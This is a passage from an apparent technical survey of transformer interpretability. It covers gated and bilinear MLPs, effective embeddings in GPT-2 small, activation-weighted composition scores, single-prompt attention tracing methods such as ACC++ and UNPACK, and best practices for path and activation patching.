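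$$\operatorname{Swish}(p)\, q, \qquad p = w_{\text{gate}}^{\top} x, \quad q = w_{\text{in}}^{\top} x, \quad \operatorname{Swish}(p) = \frac{p}{1 + e^{-p}}$$

Swish resembles GeLU, but $q$ has no activation function and can be positive or negative. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector to the stream on one token and subtract it on another. If a writer adds a small vector $\delta$ to $x$, the activation changes by

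$$\operatorname{Swish}(p)\,(w_{\text{in}}^{\top}\delta) \;+\; \operatorname{Swish}'(p)\, q\,(w_{\text{gate}}^{\top}\delta)$$

A writer that affects only $q$ has its effect multiplied by $\operatorname{Swish}(p)$. At $p = 5$ the multiplier is 4.97, far above the largest slope of a ReLU or GeLU neuron, and at $p = -5$ it is −0.03. A writer that affects only $p$ has its effect multiplied by $q$. Suppose such a writer raises $p$ from 0 to 3:

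| $q$, from other writers | Activation at $p = 0$ | Activation at $p = 3$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5.7 | +5.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | −5.7 | −5.7 |

A single gated neuron can thus do what took two ReLU neurons. Gating also makes credit harder to divide between writers. If one head supplies all of $p = 3$ and another supplies all of $q = 2$, removing either head removes the entire activation of 5.7. The two measured effects add up to 11.4, twice what the heads produce together.

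A gated neuron has two reading vectors, so scoring it requires two numbers for each writer. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two vectors are roughly perpendicular in many neurons, even when both seem to represent the same concept. They call this "double checking". If the vectors are exactly perpendicular, a write direction fully aligned with one has no overlap with the other, so something else in the stream must supply the second reading. The sign of a cosine with $w_{\text{in}}$ has no meaning without $w_{\text{out}}$, because flipping the signs of both leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

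### Strengthening or erasing a signal

MLP neurons can also change how much of a writer's signal remains for a direct edge to carry. A neuron tends to add more of what it detects when its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ resembles its input vector $w_{\text{in}}$, and to remove it when the two are roughly opposite. Gerstner and Schütze call the first kind enrichment neurons and the second kind depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the two vectors is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

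Elhage and colleagues had already noticed neurons with strongly negative cosines and suggested that they clear space in the residual stream. If such a neuron lies between two heads, an edge with a high score can be inert, because the reader receives both the writer's vector and the neuron's roughly opposite vector, and they cancel. Removing the writer's output from the whole model would change little, since the neuron would also stop writing the opposite vector. Removing only the direct edge would leave the neuron's vector uncancelled and could have a large effect.

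The cosine alone does not determine whether a gated neuron strengthens or erases a signal. When $p$ is slightly negative, $\operatorname{Swish}(p)$ is also negative, so a neuron that usually strengthens a signal will weaken it if its gate and input vectors are perpendicular.

### The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, later layers seem to get a token's identity mainly from the first MLP layer's output rather than from the token embedding. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ran the model on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents and subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. The average loss was 3.044, compared with 3.047 without the subtraction.

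Some later heads may still use the embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to convert the final stream into next-token scores, so an embedding left in the stream favours predicting the current token again. Removing it could improve next-token predictions and hide some of the harm to heads that read it. Still, the model clearly has another source of the same information.

In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, however, composition scores suggest that the neurons in every layer read the embedding more strongly than chance, as the heads do. Among neurons, the share of above-chance scores minus the share of below-chance scores rises from 8% in the first layer to 88% in the last. This is possibly because the first MLP layer writes along many of the same directions as the embedding, so a component tuned to the MLP's output also scores high with the embedding. Strong scores throughout the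 model did not mean that removing the embedding would raise the loss.

McDougall and colleagues use the output of the first MLP layer as an "effective embedding". With attention to other tokens removed, this output depends only on the token itself. One can compute it once for each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens and replace the embedding matrix with the resulting table. The table already includes the activation function's effect for every possible input, so the activation function is no longer an obstacle.

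They applied this method to head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, and tested two parts of its behaviour:

- **What it writes.** They multiplied the effective embeddings by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into token scores. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token that the head attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. On real text, the figure was 78.24% for pairs of positions with high attention.
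- **Where it attends.** They used the output vector of each token as the query and the effective embeddings as keys. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key is the token's own.

The head thus attends to an earlier copy of the token the model is about to predict, and makes that token less likely. On IOI sentences, McDougall and colleagues also split the head's preference for "Mary" over "John" into contributions from each component. The largest contributions combined the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in the query with the output of the first MLP layer in the key. A list of head-to-head edges would include the query side of this mechanism but omit the key side.

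Effective embeddings can also show the sign of a connection, which a composition score lacks. For a name mover $a$ and a later head $b$, McDougall and colleagues computed $E^{\top} (W_{OV}^{a})^{\top} W_{QK}^{b} E$, where the columns of $E$ are effective embeddings. They found that when the name mover copies a name, backup name movers attend less to that name and negative name movers attend more. This helps explain self-repair, because without the name mover's output, the backup heads copy more and the negative heads suppress less.

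The effective embedding only approximates the input a head uses on real text. On examples where head 10.7 was most useful, McDougall and colleagues kept only the component of its keys along the effective embedding. The median change in attention to the most important tokens was −0.09, a large drop given that their average attention was 0.21. The median change was smaller, at −0.06, with keys from a run in which every head could attend only to the current token and the start of the text. Those keys include the contributions of later MLP layers.

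The substitution may not suit every model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) applies the first MLP layer to the embeddings before analysing heads in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and most of its Llama-3.1 models, but leaving the layer out gave better results in Llama-3.1 70B.

### Direct couplings between neurons

For two neurons, the composition score reduces to the absolute cosine between the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input vector. Wang computed it for all 622,854,144 eligible pairs in GPT-2 small. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine with a standard deviation of 0.036. Most pairs follow the chance distribution closely, but a small number lie far outside it:

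| Absolute cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | $4 \times 10^{-41}$ | 2,066 |

Wang calls the 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 "wires". They make up about one in 300,000 of all pairs, and the highest cosine is 0.89. Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125M, which have the same number of neurons, have only 725 and 376 wires. Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 among 133 billion pairs, but the 0.5 cutoff is stricter for it because chance cosines are smaller in a wider stream. The cutoff is about 32 standard deviations for that model, compared with 14 for the smaller ones.

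These counts rule out chance alignment, but they come from the weights alone, so the neurons could be inactive or respond to unrelated texts. Wang therefore measured activations on natural text and found that the two neurons in a typical wire have related activity. Their median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

The correlation does not show that the earlier neuron drives the later one. Both might respond to French text, for example, because they read the same signal from an earlier head. The later neuron could then behave almost identically without the wire. Even a correlation of 0.31 means the two neurons share only about 10% of their variance, so most of the variation in the later neuron's activity has other sources. Taking the absolute value also combines pairs in which one neuron excites the other with pairs in which it inhibits the other. Finding out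 what a wire does would require removing the earlier neuron's contribution from the later neuron's input and measuring the change. Wang did not run this test and describes the neuron-level structure as largely untested.

Wang did test neurons that write to attention heads. The experiment ranked neurons by the sum of their squared scores with five induction heads, over all three inputs. It then replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons with their averages and measured how much of the model's ability to copy repeated random text disappeared. The controls were random sets of neurons from the same layers:

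| Neurons replaced | GPT-2 small | Random neurons | Pythia-160m | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 37.1% | 5.1% |

The scores evidently identify a group of neurons that matters for copying, but no small set is essential. The result is less specific to copying in Pythia-160m, where replacing 1,000 neurons also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42, compared with 0.09 for random neurons. The test also removes these neurons' entire output, including what other components read, so it supports the ranking as a whole more than any single edge. Copying is a hard case for neuron scores because it depends mainly on heads. Four of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small are among the three heads in their layer with the weakest neuron input. Wang suggests factual recall as a better test, since MLP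 layers have a larger role in it.

### Bilinear MLPs

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that researchers have historically treated MLPs as irreducible because of their activation functions. A bilinear MLP avoids the problem by omitting the function. Each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the stream, $(w_m^{\top} x)(v_m^{\top} x)$, and the layer writes the product along an output vector $p_m$. If a later component reads along a direction $u$, it receives

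$$\sum_m (u^{\top} p_m)(w_m^{\top} x)(v_m^{\top} x) = x^{\top} Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_m (u^{\top} p_m)\, w_m v_m^{\top}$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the weights alone and describes the layer's output along $u$ for every $x$. Only its symmetric part matters, because the antisymmetric part contributes zero to $x^\top Q x$.

The connection still depends on the input, but the weights fully specify how. If $x$ is a sum of writers' outputs $\delta_a$, then $x^{\top} Q x = \sum_{a,b} \delta_a^{\top} Q\, \delta_b$, so each pair of writers has its own fixed interaction. Removing one writer's output $\delta$ changes the result by exactly $\delta^{\top} Q \delta - 2 x^{\top} Q \delta$, with no slopes to estimate. This description leaves out layer normalization, whose gain scales both readings, so the output is proportional to the square of the gain.

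*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses the eigenvectors $e_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $Q$ to write the output as a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i \lambda_i (e_i^{\top} x)^2$. In small image classifiers, a handful of eigenvectors per class was enough to keep accuracy within 0.01% of the full model's. The paper also solves a reverse-engineering puzzle in which a bilinear model labelled images by their similarity to a secret target image. The leading eigenvector, computed from the model's weights, revealed the target.

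Their main language example comes from a six-layer model that they trained on simple stories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express activations as sums of a few directions called features. One feature of an MLP layer's output became active when the stream favoured negative words and also contained a negation such as "not", and it then raised the scores of positive words. Its $Q$ had two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Let $s$ measure how strongly the stream favours negative words and $n$ how strongly it signals negation. Two nearly equal and opposite eigenvalues can then combine these signals as

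$$(s + n)^2 - (s - n)^2 = 4sn$$

which is zero unless both are present. The two eigenvectors alone gave an estimate that had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active.

Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit as a clear case, but they also tested many features in models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors predicted the activations with a correlation above 0.75 on the tokens where the feature was active. However, the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell by only about 10%. The matrix $Q$ is exact for any direction $u$, but finding meaningful directions required data, so the analysis of a deep model does not rely on weights alone.

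Performance dropped only slightly in the models they trained. The table shows the loss of language models with about 30 million parameters for each of three kinds of MLP. ReGLU is a gated MLP that uses ReLU in place of Swish.

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data than the bilinear model to reach the same loss, but each training step took longer, so its advantage almost disappeared at equal training time. Pearce and colleagues note that a more efficient implementation could change that comparison.

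Further training can also make an existing gated model bilinear. The general form of Swish, $x \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, becomes the linear function $x/2$ at $\beta = 0$. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero in TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens, then trained the model on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same further training but kept its activation function. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

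## Correcting the score with activation data

Running the model on text, without changing anything inside it, supplies much of what a composition score leaves out: the vectors that heads actually receive, their attention weights and the normalization gains. The correction that needs the least computation changes one matrix in the score, while the one that needs the most traces a single prediction through the whole model and must be repeated for every prompt. All of these corrections measure how much signal passes along an edge, which can differ from how much the output depends on that edge.

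### Measured inputs in place of white noise

The ordinary score treats the writer's input as white noise. Let $u$ be the input that the writer actually receives, which is the normalized stream averaged with the writer's attention weights. Its second-moment matrix, $M = \mathbb{E}[uu^{\top}]$, is the average of $uu^{\top}$ over a sample of text. Using $M$ instead of the identity matrix gives a covariance-weighted score:

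$$C_M = \frac{\|R\,W M^{1/2}\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W M^{1/2}\|_F}$$

where $M^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $M$. The formula simply puts $WM^{1/2}$ in place of $W$, so the chance level of $C_M^2$ is still $1/d$, which corresponds to a $C_M$ of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The formula for the z-score also still holds, with the writer's shares $q_\ell$ taken from $WM^{1/2}$.

Suppose a writer head copies one input direction to an output direction with gain 2, and a second input direction to a perpendicular output direction with gain 1. Reader A reads only the first output direction, and reader B reads only the second. On real text, the writer's input has mean square 0.01 along the first input direction and 1 along the second, and the two components are uncorrelated.

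| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score $C$ | $2/\sqrt{5} = 0.89$ | $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$ |
| Mean square of what the writer sends | $2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$ | $1^2 \times 1 = 1$ |
| Covariance-weighted score $C_M$ | $\sqrt{0.04/1.04} = 0.20$ | $\sqrt{1/1.04} = 0.98$ |

The ranking reverses because the writer's larger gain applies to a direction that its input barely uses.

Computing $C_M$ does not require storing a 768 × 768 matrix for each head. If $o = Wu$ is the writer's output, then $C_M^2 = \mathbb{E}\|Ro\|^2 / (\|R\|_F^2 \, \mathbb{E}\|o\|^2)$. The fast method needs only a 64 × 64 matrix for each head, $G = \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]$, where $z = W_V u$ is the head's result before $W_O$. $G$ replaces the writer's matrix $g_V^a$ wherever it appears in the factored formulas. For GPT-2 small, the 144 matrices contain about 590,000 numbers in total, and once they have been estimated,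 all 28,512 scores take no longer to compute than before. With 64,000 independent samples, the typical error in $G$ would be a few percent. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a few hundred thousand tokens is a safer sample.

For key edges, subtracting the writer's mean output over each text before computing the second-moment matrix removes the part that the softmax cancels. The result is a covariance matrix. The mean should be kept for query and value edges. For all three types of edge, multiplying each output by the reader's gain at that position before averaging also corrects for normalization.

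$C_M$ still divides out the size of the writer's output, so a head that attends mostly to an attention sink and writes almost nothing can score high. The root mean square of $\|Ro\|$ is more useful for comparing writers that feed the same reader.

The corrected score accounts for the writer's attention pattern and the gains, but not the reader's softmax or the MLP layers in between. One could also replace the white noise on the other side of an attention score with the reader's real queries, by using their second-moment matrix in place of $g_Q^b$. But that treats queries and keys as independent. An induction head works because its query and one of its keys contain the same token on the same prompt, and two separate averages don't capture this match. Even a large measured signal may have no effect on the output, for example if the reader's attention is already saturated.

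### Connections whose ends are active together

MLP layers need a different correction, because many of their units are inactive on most tokens. Anthropic researchers faced this problem in 2025 when they traced circuits in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using sparsely active features, and the virtual weights between these features were hard to interpret. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from source feature $i$ to target feature $j$, and let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be their activations, which are never negative. Expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted form (TWERA) multiply the weight by a statistic measured on text:

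$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}, \qquad \text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average amount that the source adds to the target's input, counting only tokens on which the target is active. TWERA gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. It also divides by the target's mean activation, so a connection into a rare feature can still rank high. In this example, every target has an activation of 1 when it is active:

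| Connection | $V_{ij}$ | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two features are never active together | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target active on 10% of tokens, source at 1 on all of them | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Target active on 0.1% of tokens, source at 2 on all of them | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Source always keeps the target inactive | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble the first row in that they join features that were never active on the same token across millions of tokens. The researchers suggested at the time that these were interference weights, which are side effects of packing many features into one stream, but had no further evidence.

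Lack of shared activity is weak evidence when both features are rare. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 100,000 would be active together about once in 10 billion tokens. ERA and TWERA therefore need far more text than a covariance matrix, and an estimate of zero may only mean that the sample was too small.

The last row is a more serious problem because adding more text would never reveal that connection. A source that reliably keeps its target inactive gets a score of zero, however important the inhibition is. Similarly, counting only tokens on which a head is active would miss the query and key edges that keep the head attending to an attention sink.

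ERA and TWERA partly make up for the omission of MLP layers, since they show which units respond to real text. They don't include attention patterns, because they describe direct connections at a single position. Their formulas also leave out the normalization gain, although one could put it inside the average. *Characterizing interference weights* calls both measures proxies for how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. They work as proxies only if large effects inside the model carry through to the output.

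### Splitting an attention score into directions

Statistics over a large sample can't show what made a head attend to "Mary" on a particular prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, answer that question from a single run of the model:

1. Choose a head and a token from which it gives more than half of its attention to one earlier token. Franco and Crovella skip cases where that is the first token, since the head is then probably idle.
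2. Split the head's QK matrix into 64 parts by singular value decomposition, after adding a row and a column for the biases. The attention score, before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, becomes a sum of 64 terms, $\sigma_k (u_k^{\top} x_i)(v_k^{\top} x_j)$.
3. Discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms were 6, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would sum to −1, so only 6 and 5 would remain. Call the remaining set $S$.
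4. For each earlier head, project its output $o_i$ at the attending token onto the directions in $S$. Its contribution is $\sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\, u_k^{\top} o_i$. On the key side, use $v_k$ and the output at the other token.
5. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total, and repeat the procedure for each of them.

The method folds the fixed parts of layer normalization into the weights and multiplies each contribution by the measured gain. But the formula in step 4 only estimates an earlier head's share of the score. An exact formula would also multiply each term by $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\, v_k^{\top} x_j$, which measures how strongly the other token uses that direction.

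On 256 IOI prompts, heads usually needed 20 or fewer of their 64 parts, and often two or three. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one part and S-inhibition head 8.6 on about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens. Heads also used few parts on excerpts of ordinary text.

Selecting only some of the 64 parts greatly reduced the noise. When Franco and Crovella used all 64, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the known S-inhibition heads did not stand out. With the selected parts, S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both name movers. They then traced the circuit back from the three name movers. The most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in the published circuit that the trace could reach.

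The relevant directions depend on the prompt, but a fixed composition score is the same for every prompt. When a head was not attending strongly to one token, it used an entirely different set of directions. Franco and Crovella think large negative terms help keep a head from attending to a token, but their trace includes only positive terms.

The trace adds the inputs and gains that weight-only scores omit, but only for query and key edges. It leaves out MLP layers and also value edges, since it covers only where a head attends. It also doesn't predict the effect on the output. In one test, when Franco and Crovella removed the traced signals at the input of name mover 9.6, the head's attention scores fell, as expected, but the model's preference for the correct name increased.

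### Accounting for the softmax

Franco and Crovella trace attention scores before the softmax, so a signal that the softmax cancels can still get credit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a successor method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication). The method pairs every earlier component with every direction of the head's QK matrix. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the 118 earlier components (the embedding, 108 heads and nine MLP layers) and 64 directions give $118 \times 64 = 7{,}552$ candidate signals.

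Each candidate adds some amount $c_j$ to the attention score of every position $j$. Let $s$ be the position that the head attends to, and let $p_j(t)$ be the attention weight of position $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. ACC++ ranks the candidates by

$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\,\Big(c_s - \sum_j p_j(t)\, c_j\Big)\, dt$$

The bracket compares what a candidate adds at $s$ with what it adds on average. If the candidate adds the same amount everywhere, the bracket is zero, a cancellation that a composition score misses. The integral also helps with saturated patterns, where the bracket may be close to zero at $t = 1$. At smaller $t$ the weights are more even, so a candidate that helped create the pattern still gets credit.

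ACC++ then subtracts the highest-ranked candidates one by one, recomputing the attention weight each time. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold, which for the IOI prompts is 2.5 times the weight each position would have if attention were spread evenly. The subtracted candidates become the connections in the trace. Because the subtractions accumulate, the method can find a group of signals even when removing any one of them alone would leave the weight above the threshold. The calculation uses only recorded values, so it doesn't include any changes the subtraction would cause in the rest of the model.

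ACC++ also handles rotary position encoding. It applies the rotations to the token vectors instead of the QK matrix, so each head needs only one decomposition for all distances between tokens.

The traces are much smaller than those of the earlier version, ACC. The table shows the average size of a trace for one IOI prompt:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
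|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Franco and colleagues also found that most of the signals use a single direction and that the traces depend on the form of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the traces split cleanly into two groups according to which name comes first, and the signals into name mover 9.9 have a negative cosine similarity between the two groups. In Pythia-160M, the traces group by the wording of the sentence. An edge that matters for one version of the task may therefore be unimportant for another, so a few example prompts are not enough to rule an edge out.

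Different traces can still come from the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits that a patching-based search found for a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. The opposing signals into head 9.9 are stronger evidence of different mechanisms than a change in the edge list would be. Testing whether the signals from one name order also work on the other would settle the question.

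ACC++ accounts for attention patterns and normalization on query and key edges, which weight-only scores omit. It can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what made that layer produce it. It selects signals by the change they cause in one head's attention weight, and other heads may compensate for that change, so a traced signal may not affect the output. Many of them do, since removing the traced signals from the running model changed IOI performance much more than removing random signals.

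### Following credit through heads and MLP layers

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also include value edges and MLP layers. Their method, UNPACK, records one run and holds the attention weights, neuron activations and normalization gains at their measured values. It then works backwards from the prediction:

1. Give each component credit for its direct contribution to the output, such as the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John".
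2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attended to, and an MLP layer's credit among its neurons. Each share depends on how much that position or neuron added along the direction of the output.
3. Divide each share among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, these are the components that supplied its input. For a head, a third of the share goes to each of its query, key and value inputs.
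4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which makes dividing credit by their sum unstable. For example, contributions of 5 and −4 sum to 1, so their shares would be 5 and −4 times the credit being divided, and the shares would grow at every step. UNPACK prevents this by dividing by at least 80% of the total absolute contribution, here $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$, which gives shares of 0.69 and −0.56. Without such a limit, its attributions to input tokens were hardly better than chance.

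The second step matters because attention weights alone give too much credit to attention sinks. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight only, the first token received the most credit on 32% of IOI prompts, compared with none under the full rule. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) more simply treats attention itself as a graph and traces back from the answer. It then checks whether ablating the selected edges does more harm than ablating the same number of random edges, a minimum test that any single-run trace should pass.

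The trace can start at any head, so it can rank the writers into one input of one reader. Chen and colleagues did this on 100 IOI prompts for the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. The table gives the median rank of the expected class of heads, and how often the trace found that class at all:

| Writer → reader | Input | Rank without layer 0 | Found | Rank with layer 0 |
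|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition → name mover | query | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| S-inhibition → name mover | key | 10 | 48% | 21 |
| Duplicate-token → S-inhibition | value | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction → S-inhibition | value | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token → induction | key | 3 | 98% | 7 |

The second row is a control, because the S-inhibition heads in the published circuit affect queries and not keys. The method correctly distinguishes the query input from the key input, and it ranks all the published connections near the top once layer-0 heads are excluded.

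Layer-0 heads rank high whether or not the model is performing the task. Chen and colleagues compared the IOI prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats. Duplicate-token head 3.0 supplied 4.4% of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads on IOI prompts and 0.2% on the matched prompts. Head 0.11, which isn't in the published circuit, supplied 13.9% on IOI prompts and 14.4% on the matched prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 heads act like a bias, contributing about the same on every prompt. For key edges, this may be partly because the third step divides up the raw attention score at one position. That score includes any amount a writer adds equally at all positions, even though the softmax cancels it.

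Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring a single edge into a head's keys with the standard deviation, across positions, of what the writing component adds to the attention scores. They summed this measure over all later heads and compared each component's total with the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, when they removed that component's output from the inputs of later attention layers. The average rank correlation within layers was 0.72 to 0.86 in five Pythia models. This supports using the measure for a component's total influence on attention, but it doesn't test the measure on individual edges.

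UNPACK addresses all three omissions, but it describes only the computation that took place. A neuron that stayed inactive gets no credit, so the trace can't show which writer kept it inactive. UNPACK also holds the gains fixed, which excludes effects that pass through normalization. And a component can get high credit even if the model doesn't need it, as the layer-0 heads show. Chen and colleagues identified those heads on the IOI task by comparing matched prompts, but they had no such control for a second task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one.

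## Testing edges by intervention

Testing whether a model's output depends on an edge requires changing what the edge carries and seeing whether the output changes. Doing this for edges with high and low composition scores gives a measured effect to compare with each score.

### Patching one edge

Path patching, as Wang and colleagues describe it, compares an original prompt with a replacement prompt, such as an IOI sentence and the same sentence with three unrelated names. Testing one edge takes four runs:

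1. Run the model on the replacement prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record every head's output again.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the writer's output from step 1 and every other head's output from step 2. Let the MLP layers and layer normalization recompute. Record the query, key or value that the reader computes from this altered stream.
4. Run it on the original prompt with only the reader's query, key or value replaced by the recorded one, and let everything after the reader recompute. The edge's effect is the difference between this output and the output of step 2.

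Because the MLP layers respond in step 3, the measured effect includes every route from the writer through MLP layers to the reader. To test only the direct edge, as a composition score does, hold the MLP outputs at their original values too. Step 3 then needs no run, because the altered stream is a simple sum:

$$x_i^{\text{patched}} = x_i + (o_i' - o_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream that the reader receives at position $i$ on the original prompt, and $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are the writer's outputs on the original and replacement prompts. Only the input under test receives the patched stream. If patching the direct edge has no effect, but patching while letting the MLP layers respond does, the writer reaches the reader through an MLP layer.

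Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier patching studies and found that no two were the same. Among other things, the studies differed in what they patched, what they replaced it with and at which token positions. Two lists of "important edges" may therefore disagree only because the researchers used different tests.

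### What to put in the edge's place

Setting the writer's contribution to zero is the simplest option, but zero is an arbitrary baseline. A head may add much the same vector on every prompt, and later components can come to rely on that vector as a bias. Removing it can change the output even if the edge carries no information. Wang and colleagues found zeroing noisy in practice. Zeroing is especially misleading for a key edge patched at a single position, because the softmax cancels a constant only if it is present at all positions.

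Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part and removes only what varies, so the result depends on which texts go into the average. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences with three unrelated names, and they computed a separate average for each sentence template to keep the grammar the same.

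Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend values from another prompt. Such values keep the model closer to its normal states and let the researcher choose exactly what changes. But an edge that carries something the two prompts share will appear to do nothing. Wang and colleagues' tests of the four S-inhibition heads are a good example. They replaced the heads' whole outputs with values from differently altered sentences:

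| Replacement prompt | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.55 |
| Random names in the same arrangement | 2.45 |
| Same names, with the first two swapped | −0.99 |
| Second "John" changed to "Mary" | −3.16 |

These heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Replacing the names with random ones in the same arrangement leaves that position unchanged, so a test that does this would greatly underestimate the strength of the edges into the name movers.

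Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared replacing the second "John" with "Mary" to adding random noise to its embedding. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect. Using probability as the output measure, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads with name replacement, and two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head with noise. Noise also made duplicate-token head 0.10 look harmful, although that head helps with the task. They suspect that noise puts the model in states it never normally enters, and they recommend replacing tokens with other valid ones.

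In another case, patching with noise reveals a real function that patching with a valid replacement misses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the text "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it usually continues with a number. Replacing head 5.6's output with its output for a different number changed the probability of a numerical continuation only from 88.1% to 88.0%. Replacing it with the head's output for a noisy embedding lowered the probability to 82.5%. The head probably helps recognize that a number is present, whichever number it is.

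A patching test can only rule out an edge's role in carrying information that differs between the prompts. A replacement that changes everything relevant to the task is therefore a safer basis for calling an edge inert. Narrower replacements can then help identify what an important edge carries.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid having to choose a replacement by looking for gradients shared across paraphrases of the same prompt. The ten heads they ranked highest for IOI all belong to the published circuit. However, their method ranks heads and MLP matrices, so it can't determine which head feeds which.

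### The output measure and what to hold fixed

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Components add to it roughly linearly, whereas adding 2 to one logit can raise that token's probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also rise because the wrong name's logit fell, so checking the two logits separately is useful. For general text, a better measure is the loss or the KL divergence, which compares the full distribution over next tokens before and after patching.

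Composition scores have no sign, so the fair comparison is with the absolute value of an edge's effect, taken on each prompt before averaging. If an edge adds 0.5 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the others, its average effect is zero but its average absolute effect is 0.5. The table should also include the signed average, because some heads consistently push toward the wrong answer.

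It also helps to record the change in the reader itself, such as its attention to "Mary". Some inert edges don't affect the reader, while others change it substantially but the rest of the model either doesn't use the change or compensates for it.

The result also depends on which parts of the model recompute after the patch:

| Part of the model | Held at its original value | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
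| MLP layers between the heads | tests the direct edge | adds routes through MLP layers |
| Normalization gain at the reader | isolates what the edge delivers | also rescales every other edge into the reader |
| Reader's attention pattern | correct for value edges | necessary for query and key edges |
| Components after the reader | measures the reader's direct effect on the output | includes later heads that use the change or compensate for it |

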